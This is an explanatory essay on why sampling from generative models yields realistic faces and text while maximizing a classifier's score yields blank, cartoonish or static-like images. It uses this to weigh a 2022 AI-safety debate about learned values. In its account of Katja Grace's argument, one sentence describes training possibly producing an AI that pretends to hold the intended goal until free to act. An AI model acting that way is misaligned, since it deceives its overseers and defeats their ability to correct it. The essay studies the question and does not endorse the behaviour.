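# Sampling from a generative model versus maximizing a learned classifier

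## Why generated faces became evidence about AI values

A generative model produces new items, such as images or texts, with roughly the same frequencies as the items in its training data. A classifier takes an item and returns the probability that it belongs to a named class, such as "face". Both are trained on examples, and in a loose sense both learn what faces look like. A random draw from a good generative model of faces looks like a photograph of a person, but the image that an ordinary face classifier rates highest, out of all possible images, usually looks like nothing a person would recognize.

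The contrast between sampling and maximizing matters to engineers because many image generators combine the two. It has also come to matter in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. Suppose training gives a powerful AI system an approximate version of human values. A future shaped by that system might be close to a good one, as generated faces are close to real ones. Or it might resemble a good future as little as the classifier's top-rated image resembles a face.

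### The exchange of 2022

The dispute goes back to January 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that human value has many components, and that a future lacking just one of them can be worthless. In his best-known example, a mind with nearly every human value except boredom might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

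In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk, such as human extinction), Katja Grace (2022) disputed Yudkowsky's description of value as "fragile". She wrote that the boredom example shows that value does not survive having a component set to zero, but is little evidence about smaller errors. She would expect smaller errors from a system that learns by imitating a lot of data. Human faces are also fragile by Yudkowsky's reasoning, since a face without a nose stops looking like a face, but face generators do not leave out noses. Grace pointed to This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, and included eight of them without picking the good ones. She admitted that she had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that engineers could make such failures quite rare if they cared to.

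She thought the 2009 argument was about a different procedure from deep learning, one in which a person writes a list of human values from memory. That person may forget to include boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose.

The faces also supported a more general argument in the same essay. Grace lets d stand for the distance between the values people try to train into an AI and the values it ends up with. She says d could be large because a finite set of training examples leaves room for error, or because training might accidentally produce a system that has some other goal and pretends to have the intended one until it is free to act. If engineers avoid the second outcome, she finds it plausible that d is very small. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

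Nate Soares, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, replied briefly to the essay on Twitter. On this part he wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Pressed to explain, he said that Grace's section seemed to establish that AI systems can figure out what a face is, which he granted. But he said that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result is not very much like a human face. He called this one objection among many, including whether anyone can aim an AI at a human concept in the first place.

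The first objection to Soares came from a commenter with a machine-learning background, who found the request for the "faciest possible thing" confused. Someone who wants a face samples one from the generator. One can also search for the image that maximizes a classifier's output, but nobody uses face generators that way, and the commenter asked why that should be the test.

Soares's defenders replied that the test has to match the task. If you want to write a very good essay, you need the one that ranks highest by your standard of quality, not the one people are most likely to write, so your standard has to be accurate for the very best essays. On this view, the face generators prove little, because they never have to maximize anything. Critics replied that good essays also come from knowing what essays are like and drawing from the good ones, not from maximizing a quality rating. By then,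 people were discussing at least three different operations on at least two different kinds of model, often using the same words.

### Densities and scores

A color image 256 pixels on a side is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, so every image of that size is a point, x, in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Nearly all of these points look like static. Given a probability density, p(x), the chance that a random image falls in a tiny region around x is about p(x) times the region's volume. "The most probable image" means the image with the highest density.

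A generative model is a learned approximation to the distribution p(x) that the training data came from. Sampling means drawing an item at random according to the model's probabilities. Some generative models can produce samples but provide no way to look up the density of a given image. StyleGAN, the network behind the face website, turns 512 random numbers into a face but doesn't give the face's density. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, allow both sampling and an estimate of the density.

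A classifier contains something else. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of faces and other pictures, and suppose it learns perfectly. Its output is then

P(face | x) = p_face(x) / (p_face(x) + p_other(x)),

where p_face and p_other are the densities of the two kinds of picture. The output depends only on the ratio between them. Take an image A with density 1,000 among faces and 10 among other pictures (the units do not matter). The classifier gives it 0.99. Now take an image B with density 0.001 among faces and 0.0000001 among other pictures. The classifier gives it 0.9999. B is a million times rarer than A among faces, and it still comes out ahead, because it is rarer still among everything else. No mistake in the classifier is needed for this to happen.

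StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), so training it involves a classifier. Engineers train a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which classifies images as either real photographs or the generator's work. The formula above applies with "generated" in place of "other". If the generator becomes perfect, the two densities are equal everywhere and the best possible discriminator returns one half for every image, which makes it useless for ranking faces. Even before that point, the discriminator has been trained only on photographs of faces and one generator's imperfect imitations of them, not on images of other things, such as teapots.

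Engineers train a reward model on human ratings or comparisons to predict how much people would like an item. The number that a classifier or reward model gives an item x is its score, s(x). The argmax of s(x) is the item with the highest score out of all possible items, including those that no camera has produced and no person has rated.

Papers on diffusion models use "score" to mean the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which an item's log-density rises fastest. It is unrelated to classes or ratings, so "density gradient" is a less confusing name.

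### Three questions about the same faces

With these terms, the parties to the 2022 exchange turn out to have been answering different questions.

The eight faces in Grace's essay are samples from p(x), so they show what a typical face looks like under that distribution. They look right, and they have the particular details found in photographs of strangers, such as a stray hair, an odd shadow, or slightly uneven teeth. Almost everything a good model produces is like this, because such images together hold nearly all the probability.

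The most probable input to an image generator need not produce the most probable image. The commenter who objected to Soares more or less assumed that the most probable image under p(x) must be an especially normal face, and offered a demonstration. StyleGAN's input is 512 numbers drawn from bell curves centered on zero, so setting them all to zero picks the most probable input, and the resulting face is perfectly ordinary. However, a generator spreads some regions of its input space over many images and packs others tightly together, and the packing raises the density of the resulting images. In StyleGAN's case, there isn't even an ordinary density to maximize, because faces made from 512 numbers lie on a surface of at most 512 dimensions, and the space of all images has far more.

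Diffusion models do have a density over images, so the question has a well-defined answer for them. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which such models assign the highest density. Surprisingly, the search found blurry pictures with much less detail than regular samples, and also cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Similarly, as one participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out, the most probable essay under a language model is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length.

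Soares was asking which image a face classifier scores highest, which is the argmax of s(x) and does not depend on p(x). The search does not favor plausible images, so it can end on one that no person would call a face. His remark does not specify the classifier. Some readers took him to mean a GAN's discriminator, and others an image classifier that tells faces from other objects. These are trained to make different distinctions, so their highest-scoring images may differ. One participant applied the question to people, guessing that an image tuned to excite a particular person's face-detecting circuits as strongly as possible would also look monstrous. Another thought that cartoonists may already do this when they exaggerate features, and cartoon faces do not look monstrous.

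### How much error each operation tolerates

The choice of operation matters for the fragility claim because sampling and maximizing put different demands on what a model has learned. Suppose a generative model's distribution is within δ of the true one, in the sense that no set of images differs in probability by more than δ between the two. If one real photograph in a million shows a face without a nose, and δ is one in a thousand, then at most about one generated face in a thousand lacks a nose. Errors that are small on the whole stay small in the output. (That is a comfort only where a single failure is cheap. A website can show somebody a face made of green goo and carry on.)

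For maximizing, let U(x) be the true value of an item and V(x) the learned version, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any item whatever. Write v for the item that maximizes V and u for the item that maximizes U. Then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε,

so whoever picks the item that is best by the learned standard loses at most 2ε by the true one. Grace's intuition that small errors are harmless therefore holds for a maximizer too, on the condition that the errors are small everywhere. Training does not check that condition. It checks agreement on items like those in the training data, and V can match U closely on all of them while being far too high on some strange item that never came up. A sampler would almost never produce that item. A search through all items for the highest V may well return it.

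Yudkowsky's example fits this pattern fairly well. A set of values without boredom could rank ordinary human lives almost correctly, because ordinary lives contain little exact repetition. But it would rank a future of one perfect moment on a loop far too highly, and no case from ordinary life would reveal the mistake. The example doesn't show whether learned values would have such a gap, or whether anything would search hard enough to find it.

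There are also options between plain random sampling and an all-out search for the highest score. An engineer can use a classifier or reward model to shift a generative model's samples toward higher scores, and can choose how strong the shift is. Diffusion models that generate images on request often work this way, and some of Grace's defenders expected that an AI making plans could too.

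## Sampling, and why the most probable image is not a typical one

### From random numbers to a face

To make a face for This Person Does Not Exist, StyleGAN first passes 512 random numbers through a small network that turns them into another list of numbers, called the style. A larger network then starts from a fixed grid of 4 by 4 points and doubles its resolution until it has an image 1,024 pixels on a side. The style adjusts every stage, mostly affecting the pose and shape of the face on the coarse grids and the coloring and small details on the fine ones. StyleGAN makes each new face from a new set of random numbers in a single pass, without comparing candidates or searching for a better one.

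The skill comes from training. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, give the original objective for GANs, which is the sum of two averages:

average of log D(x) over photographs x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z.

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is a photograph, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from the random numbers z. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise this sum and adjusting the generator to lower it. The generator receives only the direction in which its pixels would have to change to raise the discriminator's output, and it never receives a photograph.

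Suppose that early in training one in ten generated faces lacks a nose, compared with one in a million photographs. By the formula for an ideal classifier, the best discriminator gives a noseless face a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of being a photograph, and the generator's next adjustments make such faces less common. Training also increases features that the generator produces too rarely. If a fifth of the photographs show glasses but 2% of the generated faces do, then, going by the glasses alone, the best discriminator gives a face with glasses a 91% chance of being real, and the generator's adjustments make glasses more common.

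Nobody has to write down that faces have noses or that some people wear glasses. Any difference in frequency that the discriminator can detect becomes something for the generator to correct. A child drawing from memory gets no such correction. (GANs do often fall short on variety, and some get stuck producing only a few kinds of image.)

### Denoising along the density gradient

Diffusion models reach a similar result without a discriminator. Engineers add random noise of variance t to each number in a photograph, x, to get a noisy image, y. They then train a network to guess x from y, penalizing it by the squared error summed over all the pixels. The guess with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is given y. That average is nearly the original photograph when there is little noise, but a blur of many different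 faces when there is a lot.

This is why a diffusion model doesn't leave out noses either. Nearly every photograph consistent with a half-obscured face has a nose in about the same place, so a network that predicted smooth skin there would have a higher loss on nearly every training image.

The same guess also supplies the density gradient. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, use a result called the Miyasawa–Tweedie identity. Write p_t for the density of images that carry noise of variance t, and E[x | y] for the average clean image given y. Then

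gradient of log p_t(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / t.

At any noisy image, the density of noisy images rises fastest in the direction of the network's best estimate of the clean image. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore learned the density gradient at every noise level.

To make a new face, the sampler starts with pure noise, and the network estimates the clean image, which at this stage is a blur. The sampler moves the image a small part of the way toward that estimate, adds a little fresh noise (less than the step removed), and repeats at a slightly lower noise level, often hundreds of times. The early steps determine the broad layout, and the later ones fill in the hair and skin.

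A sampler can draw a fair sample in two standard ways. It can follow the density gradient at full strength and add fresh noise at each step, which keeps it from simply climbing toward the most probable image, or it can follow the gradient at half strength and add no noise. In the ideal case, both methods produce images with the same frequencies. Following the gradient at full strength without the noise produces quite different results.

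### Can people tell?

Recent tests of realism disagree more than one might expect. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 110 online participants 96 faces each, half real and half generated. The real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a photograph collection also used to train StyleGAN. For each photograph, the researchers asked ChatGPT to generate a fictional person with matching characteristics, background and lighting. Participants got 43% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. According to the researchers' statistical model, people correctly identified about 62% of the photographs but only 20% of the generated faces.

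Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got nearly the opposite result. Their 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, drawn from 70 FFHQ photographs, 70 ChatGPT images and 70 images from Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2%, though ChatGPT's portraits were harder to spot than Imagen's.

Both studies used FFHQ photographs and ChatGPT images, so the gap between their results needs explaining. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the color, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated face to match its photograph, which may account for part of the gap. Among Kim and Kim's participants on phones, those who relied on texture or a painting-like look scored higher, and such adjustments could hide those clues. Kim and Kim also gave participants four practice trials with feedback, which may also have helped. Neither study tested these explanations. In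 a third experiment, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people scored 54% on a mix of photographs and images from the generator Midjourney, but Pavão had chosen difficult cases.

ChatGPT and Midjourney also make pictures on request, so these are not plain draws from a model of faces. Earlier experiments with StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, give better evidence about plain draws. Kramer and colleagues cite several in which people couldn't tell its faces from photographs, or called them real more often than they did the photographs. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites one explanation for the second finding, that people perceive the generated faces as more average and less memorable. This may not hold for newer generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports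 that participants called 37% of real faces real but only 21% of faces from diffusion models, and rated the real faces as slightly more average.

Text sampled from a language model can also pass for human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

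So people can still recognize the output of some generators as fake, at least when nobody has matched the images to photographs. But the clues that helped in Kim and Kim's study were surface details, such as skin that looks painted. The images were still recognizable as faces, which is all that Grace's argument requires.

### A biased coin and a screen of static

We can't tell from any of this what the most probable image looks like. Statisticians call the most probable item the mode, and in problems with many variables it can be completely unlike a typical sample.

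If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 1,000 times, the most probable sequence, or mode, is all heads, since heads is the likelier result on each toss. Its probability is 0.6 to the power 1,000, or about 1.4 × 10^−222, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails is even less probable, at about 5 × 10^−293, which is smaller by a factor of about 10^70. However, there are about 5 × 10^290 sequences of that kind and only one with all heads. You will get exactly 600 heads about 2.6% of the time, and between 550 and 650 heads about 99.9% of the time. The sequences in that range form a typical set, which together holds nearly all the probability.

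The mode also has no tails, although every sequence that anyone will actually see has hundreds. Tails is not rare, but it is the less likely result at every toss, so always choosing the likelier result removes it entirely.

The simplest example for images is random static, in which each of an image's 196,608 numbers varies independently around middle gray, following a bell curve. The most probable image is an even gray rectangle. A sample's distance from it is the square root of the sum of its numbers' squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 196,608 and the distance is about 443. Practically every sample lies between 440 and 447 standard deviations from the gray rectangle.

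The gray rectangle is the most probable picture of static, but it doesn't look like static. Its density is about 10^42,693 times the density at a typical sample, yet samples never come near it because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the distance to the rectangle divides the available volume by 2^196,608, which outweighs any gain in density.

Real photographs are not independent noise, but volume matters for them too. Guth and colleagues explain this with a simplified case. Suppose a kind of image makes up a fraction f of the total and fills its region of image space evenly. Its density is f divided by the region's volume. If the region has width r in each of d dimensions, then

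log density = log f − d log r.

An image's density is very little help in judging how often images of its kind appear, because density is proportional to the frequency of that kind divided by the width of its region raised to the power d. Suppose that one image in a million is a simple drawing, and that the region of drawings is 10% narrower in each dimension than the region of photographs. With 196,608 dimensions, the drawings are denser than the photographs by a factor of about 10^8,990, but a sampler still returns a drawing only once in a million tries.

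### The densest images

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* uses an approximate search for dense images. In principle, a sampler can track the most probable clean image for a given noisy one exactly, but for images 256 pixels on a side each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The paper's sampler instead runs normally until the noise has fallen to a chosen level, then follows the density gradient at full strength without adding fresh noise. This reaches the mode only when the data follow a bell curve, which photographs do not, so the results are much denser than ordinary samples but not necessarily the densest images.

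With a model of small photographs, none of the 512 ordinary samples drawn at each of several noise levels was denser than the shortcut's images. With a model trained on FFHQ faces, the shortcut's images were denser than ordinary samples by an average of about five bits for each of the image's 196,608 numbers, or a density ratio of roughly 10^297,000.

The appearance of the dense images depends on when the sampler switches. If it switches at a high noise level, the image comes out blank. At moderate levels the image looks like a cartoon, and at low levels it is blurry. A natural reading is that the shortcut simplifies whatever the sampler has not yet settled, which is the whole picture early on, the shading and texture later, and only the fine detail at the end. This would also explain how a model can draw cartoons when its training data has none, since it would already have a photograph's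 layout and fill in the rest as plainly as it can. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used text-to-image model, behaved in much the same way even when the prompt began with "A photo of".

Two further tests in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* show that density tends to be higher for images that contain less information. In the first, the researchers blurred 192 FFHQ photographs at six strengths. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. In the second, they compared density with file size after lossless compression, a rough measure of the information in an image. Density rose as file size fell, with a correlation of 97%. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it pools sharp photographs with their blurred versions at every strength, and the correlation among ordinary sharp photographs could be weaker.

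Other models also assign higher density to simple images. Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate log-density directly, using photographs of varied subjects shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and applied a grayscale version to 50,000 photographs it had not trained on. The photographs with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. A plain gray image scored higher than any of the example photographs they display. A follow-up with color images, *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), found that the grayscale photographs in the collection got much higher densities than the color ones. That makes sense because in a grayscale picture, one number determines all three color values at each pixel.

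Krusinga and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits and a second network to estimate the probability density the GAN assigns to any image. The digits with the highest density were all 1s. When they removed every 1 from the training data, 1s still had the highest density. Even a GAN trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned images of 1s a higher density than most photographs.

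Krusinga and colleagues argue that bad models don't fully explain this pattern, because the densities are often accurate. Handwritten 1s, for example, resemble each other so closely that they are packed tightly together, so a correct density should be high there even though 1s are no more common than other digits. Guth and colleagues provide some support. They trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, and the networks assigned nearly the same densities, so the pattern doesn't come from memorizing particular pictures. Both networks could still share a bias. The researchers also warn that the densities aren't guaranteed to be accurate for images unlike the training data, and a perfectly blank image may be one of these.

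*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports that its model gives sharper photographs a higher density than blurrier ones, which seems to conflict with the finding that blurring an image raises its density. But it compares different photographs, not sharp and blurred copies of the same one. A crisp object on a white background is both sharp and simple, so the findings may be compatible. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that blurrier images always have higher density.

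Typical sequences of coin tosses all have fairly similar probabilities, at least on a logarithmic scale, but the photographs in Guth and colleagues' test set differ in density by a factor of up to 10^14,000. Sparse and busy pictures both turn up in an ordinary collection, so the busy ones, which have lower density, must occupy a volume larger by nearly the same factor. A typical set of photographs therefore isn't one thin shell like the samples of static. It includes some quite plain photographs, though even these are far from blank images.

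Very low density is also a bad sign. Krusinga and colleagues found that the least dense of 50,000 images from each of their GANs were badly malformed. Good samples have densities between the extremes, so a rule such as "prefer denser images" can improve the images at first and then make them worse.

### The face at the center

StyleGAN makes an ordinary face from an input of all zeros, which is its most probable input. This doesn't show that the most probable image is typical, because the generator stretches and squeezes the input space, so the most probable image can come from a different input.

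Suppose the input z is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output is e^z. The most probable input, 0, gives an output of 1, but the most probable output is about 0.37, which comes from an input of −1. The function squeezes negative inputs together, so the density is 0.66 at an output of 0.37 but only 0.40 at an output of 1. With 512 independent numbers of this kind, the density at the most probable output is about 10^111 times the density at the output from the most probable input.

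For a GAN, Krusinga and colleagues use the general version of this calculation. Let J be the table of how much each pixel changes when each input number changes. Measured along the surface of images that the generator can make,

log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ).

The last term is the logarithm of the factor by which the generator stretches volume around z. Setting the inputs to zero maximizes the first term without accounting for the second.

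The second term also varies with what is in the picture. Stable Diffusion and similar models run the denoising on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network, the decoder, then expands into pixels. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) reports that visually complex images come from places where the decoder stretches space more. By the formula, this lowers their density in pixel space, in line with the preference for simple images. (Oddly, the same passage describes generative models as favoring complex images, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

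The central face is not a typical draw either. A random list of 512 such numbers lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the center, for the same reason that static lies 443 from gray. StyleGAN's software also rescales each input to a fixed length, so training never included an input of all zeros.

The face probably looks so normal because it is close to an average of what StyleGAN has learned. Engineers often improve StyleGAN's samples by pulling them partway toward the center, using a setting called ψ, where 1 means no pull and 0 would give the central face every time. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that faces at 0.3 are of high quality but look very much alike. Hair and eyewear vary more at 0.7, and expressions and head direction also vary more at 1. This shows that StyleGAN has arranged faces sensibly, with ordinary ones in the middle, which supports Grace's side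 of the argument. When Krusinga and colleagues measured density on a learned description of each image instead of on its pixels, the rankings again matched people's intuitions.

Whether the most probable face looks normal depends on the coordinates used to measure density. Switching from pixels to StyleGAN's inputs moves the mode from one image to another, but it doesn't change the samples, because the chance of drawing a face with glasses, for example, is the same in both coordinate systems. The mode is therefore a rather poor basis for an argument on either side.

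Pixel-space modes do not have to look strange. In *Polarity Sampling*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk measured how much a generator stretched space around each of a large set of random inputs (about 200,000 was enough in their tests). They then chose the inputs with the least stretching, which produce the images with the highest probability density. For a GAN trained on animal faces, these images showed younger animals with smoother textures. For another, trained on many kinds of object, they tended to drop the background and emphasize the object's distinctive features. These images are simpler than usual but still recognizable.

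The GAN's results probably differ from the blank and cartoon images because a GAN can only return images that some input produces. If no input produces a blank picture, no search over inputs will find one. A diffusion model assigns some density to every possible image, so a search can end at an unrealistic one. Neither search involves a classifier, and a blank picture would presumably get a very low score for "face".

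### The most probable text

Language models have the same problem, and it is easier to measure in them because each text has a probability, not just a density. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne (2019) studied a network that translated English into German. Translation software normally uses an approximate search that keeps a limited number of promising partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne designed a search that was certain to find the most probable translation and ran it on a whole standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words.

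Even a fairly good model can make an empty translation the most probable one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping before the first word. Suppose also that a correct translation has 20 words, and that the network gives each a probability of one half, since there is usually another good way to continue. The correct translation then has a probability of about 1 in a million, so the empty one is about 100 times as probable. If you sample, you will get an empty translation about once in 10,000 tries, but if you search for the most probable translation, you will get it every time.

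Unlike in the coin example, the cause here is partly a real error in the network's probabilities. Human translators almost never produce an empty translation, so the network should have given that outcome a much lower probability. But the error is tiny when measured by frequency, so training that matches frequencies does little to remove it. The approximate search did better than the exact one because it usually failed to find the empty translation.

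Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the language model GPT-2 continue passages of ordinary writing. When they searched for highly probable continuations, the model repeated the same phrases in loops, because each repetition made the next one more probable. Human writing is less predictable, and people regularly choose words that a model would rank well below the top. Sampling from all possible words sometimes produced nonsense, because there are so many improbable words that one of them gets chosen fairly often. Holtzman and colleagues instead sampled only from the most probable words that together make up most of the probability. This excludes the improbable words without always choosing the most probable one.

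Current chatbots usually give sensible answers even when an operator sets them to pick the most probable next word every time. This is limited evidence against the pattern, because picking the most probable word at each step may not produce the most probable whole answer. Developers have also trained these models further on examples and ratings of good answers, which concentrates probability on fewer responses.

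## What maximizes a classifier's score, and when it looks right

### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. To find an image that a trained classifier scores highly, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the image instead. They start from a blank image or random noise and calculate how the score for a chosen class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They then change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeat the process, often hundreds of times. This method, called gradient ascent on the input, reaches a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest one, so in practice "the image a classifier scores highest" means one that it scores very highly.

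Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran this search on a network trained with 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. If S(x) is the network's raw score for a class, they looked for an image x with a high value of

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image, and λ sets how heavily to penalize extreme values. Their pictures contain recognizable pieces of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. The pieces tend to appear several times over in one image, without forming a whole animal or cup.

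A classifier calculates a raw score S for every class, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each class's exp S by the sum of exp S over all classes. When Simonyan and colleagues maximized the probability of a class instead of its raw score, the pictures were much less clear. They point out that the probability of "goose" can rise because the scores of the other 999 classes fall, even if the image doesn't become any more like a goose.

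### Static at 99.99% confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, also hoped for recognizable pictures but mostly got unrecognizable ones. They used an evolutionary search, which alters an image at random and keeps the new version if the classifier gives it a higher probability for some class. One of their networks misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits. Within 50 rounds, the search produced images that look like static to a person but that this network labeled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

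The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of search, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although static reached 99% for 45 of them. When the search instead drew its images with a program that favors symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels reached 99.99%, again with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a penalty like the one in Simonyan and colleagues' formula made the images easier to recognize and slightly lowered the confidence.

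A probability can't exceed 1, so these images don't necessarily score much higher than real photographs. But a photograph of a lion and a square of static can both get a probability near 1 for "lion", so a search that starts from static can reach 99.99% without ever producing an image that looks like a lion.

The patterned images are more informative than the static because a viewer who knows the class can often see what made the network confident. The "starfish" is orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. They infer that the network had learned the parts of objects better than their overall arrangement.

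They also tried to prevent fooling by averaging the outputs of three different networks, but the search still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. They then added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and retrained the network. With handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because each new network had new fooling images. With ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12% after one round. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of drawing program into its "fooling" class, so it had partly learned to detect the program's style.

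### DeepDream and the hand-made constraints

Pictures from Google made this kind of search famous in 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka started from an ordinary photograph, chose a layer of the network, and changed the pixels to strengthen whatever that layer already detected. The method became known as DeepDream. Clouds turned into animals, many of them dogs or parts of dogs, because ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog. When they started from noise and changed the pixels to raise a network's score for dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting the weights.

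The search from noise worked only when Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighboring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, 2017) describes several such constraints and reports that without them the search produces noise and meaningless fine patterns. One constraint penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly between steps, which leaves only the patterns that survive these changes. Engineers can also search the inputs of a generative model instead of the pixels, so that every candidate looks somewhat like a photograph.

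All of these constraints add information about photographs that the class score doesn't supply. The resulting images are hard to interpret because a viewer can't easily tell how much comes from the classifier and how much from the constraint.

The problem persists in newer vision networks. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the established tricks scaled poorly to deeper networks. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Fel's team fixed the strengths at the average for natural photographs and let the search change only the positions, which gave clearer pictures.

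Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker got better results with a weaker constraint in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025). They used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. Ordinary gradient ascent on CLIP's score produces meaningless patterns. Fort and Whitaker instead built the image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once so that broad shapes could change as easily as fine detail. This produced recognizable pictures of the scenes in the captions without training a generator or altering CLIP.

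That result supports a little of what each side said in 2022. Nothing in the stack of layers describes a dog or a face, so most of the information about how things look must have come from CLIP, roughly as Grace would expect. But CLIP also gives high scores to the meaningless patterns, and a search that can change any pixel finds those instead, as Soares would expect.

### The term that the search leaves out

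Nguyen and colleagues thought the likeliest cause was the difference between a classifier and a generative model, which Bayes' rule makes precise. For an image x and a class y, such as "face",

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y).

The left side is the log-density of x among images of faces. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the classifier's output. The last term depends only on how common faces are, so it is the same for every image. Maximizing the classifier's output therefore ignores log p(x), which measures how plausible x is as an image of any kind.

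The missing term, log p(x), is usually far larger than the remaining term, log p(y|x). If a classifier gives a photograph a face probability of 90% and a square of static 99.99%, their values of log p(y|x) are about −0.105 and −0.0001, so the static scores about 0.1 higher. Even among the small photographs that Guth and colleagues tested, log p(x) varied by about 32,000.

Adding log p(x) back and maximizing the sum has the opposite fault, because log p(x) can outweigh the classifier's term. A nearly blank picture with a face probability of one in a thousand loses only 6.9 units on the classifier's term but could gain thousands on log p(x), so the result would be close to the mode of p(x). The log p(x) term is more useful for sampling than for maximizing.

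### What training doesn't determine

The ideal classifier from the first section could correctly give a rare image a higher score than a common one. Real classifiers also make mistakes, which can be very large on images absent from training. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most work on machine learning has assumed that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For photographs, that distribution almost never produces a square of static.

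The network must still return some number for the static, and a simple calculation gives a possible reason why that number can be extreme. Suppose the raw score were just a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 pixel values (three for each pixel of an image 224 pixels on a side), with values from 0 to 1 and weights of either +0.01 or −0.01. If you change each value by 1/255 (one step of brightness), up or down at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015. If you instead raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each value that has a negative one, by the same 1/255, the score rises by 5.9. In a classifier with two classes, that can turn a probability of 1% into 79%, though a person would see no difference in the image.

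Over short distances, real networks behave somewhat like weighted sums. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small to see that still alters the network's output. Gradient ascent from noise uses the same weakness but doesn't have to stay close to a photograph.

A classifier can do well on ordinary tests and still make such errors. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples, Zack Davis describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a very simple task, telling whether a point lay on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so a deliberate search could find points on the spheres that the network misclassified.

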